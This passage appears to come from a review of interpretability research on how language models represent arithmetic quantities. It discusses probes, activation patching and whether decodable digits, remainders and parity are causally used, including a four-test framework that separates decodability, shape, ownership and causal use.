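| B = 3 instead of 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| D = 2 instead of 3 | 18 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

Changing N or B in the donor never changed the answer, so the output positions were not reading the quotient from this token, only which digit was requested. A search for the attention routes that matter kept 28% of the possible connections between positions and preserved 93.40% accuracy. Consistent with the donor result, these routes carried N, B and D to the output mostly separately, so the model combines them late.

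The paper claims only that being able to read the quotient at this token doesn't show that the model gets its answer from the quotient there. The paper leaves open how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the model may still compute the quotient at some point. The claim also doesn't apply to the probe for the final answer, which reads from the position where the model writes that answer.

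*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar split in small transformers that complete sequences of nested brackets. A linear probe can read how many brackets are open, but erasing the directions the probe uses had little effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random position. However, changing the attention block's queries and keys showed that the erased quantities do help direct attention. So a model can use a quantity at one step even when erasing it from the residual stream changes almost nothing.

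### Four claims about the same activations

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate these issues systematically. They argue that a probe result mixes four claims:

1. The activations contain the quantity in readable form.
2. They arrange its values in a particular shape.
3. The shape belongs to that quantity, not to a related one.
4. The model's output depends on the shape.

They tested all four in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, on sums and products of numbers up to 99, using only problems the model solved. Each test applies to one cell, a combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. All activations come from the equals sign.

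Of the 1,620 cells without preprocessing, 89% passed the first test, which is easy to pass for the reasons given earlier. The second test compares six shapes with a smooth curve that has no periodic part. Every clear winner was either a torus (two circles combined) or a ribbon (a helix whose radius grows or shrinks with the value). This partly supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, since a ribbon with constant radius is a helix.

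The third test, for ownership, is the most original and the hardest to interpret. It removes the directions of related quantities from the activations, fits the shape again, and checks whether the shape's advantage over the smooth curve has grown. If it has, the shape belongs to the quantity being tested; otherwise, it comes from the related quantities.

In the earlier example, 23 × 17 = 391, the related quantities for the last digit include the product of the units digits, 21. A last digit of 1 can come from the units products 1, 21 and 81, so the average activation for last digit 1 is a weighted average of the averages for those three products. The directions that separate the last digits therefore lie in the space spanned by the directions that separate the products, and removing the product directions also removes the last-digit directions. All 30 verdicts on the last digit were "inherited".

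Almost any model would get this result, including one that immediately reduces 21 to its last digit and discards the rest. In that model, the averages for 1, 21 and 81 would coincide, and removing the directions for the units product would again remove the last digit. An inherited shape is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a separate representation of the remainder.

Kumar and colleagues also note that the removal can delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, which makes an owned shape look inherited, and that an inherited shape can look owned if the list omits a related quantity. The rule is also strict, because it counts a shape as inherited even if the shape survives the removal with somewhat weaker support. Of the 1,330 shapes tested, 19% were classed as owned and 81% as inherited, and the 81% is best read as an upper estimate.

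The fourth test erased the directions that the shape occupies. This lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 points for erasing all the directions the probe found. A shape passed if erasing it changed the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than erasing random directions did. The pass rate was 41% for owned shapes and 42% for inherited ones, so knowing whether a shape is owned or inherited is almost no help in predicting whether the model uses it.

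Random directions are a weak baseline. Five random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain very little of an activation's variation, so erasing them barely disturbs the model. The directions probed for different quantities also overlap heavily, so the damage from erasing one quantity may come from losing another.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. One is the sum of the tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20, for example 2 + 4 = 6 in 27 + 45. Removing the two digits made the sum's shape stand out more, and erasing the sum lowered accuracy by 35.5 points. The ownership rule is so strict that 46 is a poor estimate of how often models use what probes read, but it does show that probe results rarely withstand every reasonable objection at once.

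The study's 108 quantities include the parity of each operand and of the answer, and whether the answer ends in 0. None of these divisibility properties has a list of related quantities, so none received an ownership verdict or counts in the results on causal use. Only two of the 46 successful cells concern a digit of an operand.

### When a remainder has causal evidence

The clearest evidence comes from small models trained on modular arithmetic. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes models trained on modular addition and subtraction that still performed well when their MLP activations kept only their mean and five Fourier components. When just those five components were removed, performance collapsed. The components are therefore both sufficient and necessary. But a model that has to output a remainder must represent it somewhere, so this result can't be assumed to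 hold for language models.

In language models, the evidence that the model uses what the probe reads is strongest for the last digit. In the multiplication problems of Kumar and colleagues, erasing the shape for the answer's last digit lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.78 in GPT-J, 0.82 in Pythia and 0.40 in Llama, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The drops in GPT-J and Pythia pass the threshold of 0.5. The experiment can't show whether the model was using the last digit or the product of the units digits, because the two share the same directions.

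Gemma 4 writes one digit at a time, which allows a more specific test. Juan and colleagues separated the 22 directions into nine that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that have no effect on the output layer. They then swapped the values along those 13 directions between numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the shared first digit, with a probability of about 0.965. In 77.6% of cases, it then wrote the other number's second digit, which is that number's remainder modulo 10.

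An experimenter who checked only the next token would have concluded that the hidden directions have no effect. However, this result does not test a remainder probe, because Juan and colleagues chose the 22 directions for their effect on the answer, and the hidden ones identify the number as a whole.

It is less certain that GPT-J uses parity. Parity is one of the four circles in the helix, and the helix as a whole matters for addition, but the patching result for a mod 2 can't show that the model uses parity. No one appears to have published an intervention on remainders modulo 3, 4 or 7 in pretrained language models, including in the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, where a linear probe reads n mod 3 almost perfectly.

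The same is true of valuations, although patching would be a good way to test them. Suppose a model correctly answers how many times 2 divides 72, and probes for successive powers of 2 give a direction for divisibility by 8. Patching that direction from 76, which is divisible by 4 but not by 8, should change the answer from 3 to 2. Patching it from 88, which has the same valuation as 72, should leave the answer at 3. The patch from 76 should also leave the answer to "72+5=" at 77. If it doesn't, the direction carries more than the valuation.
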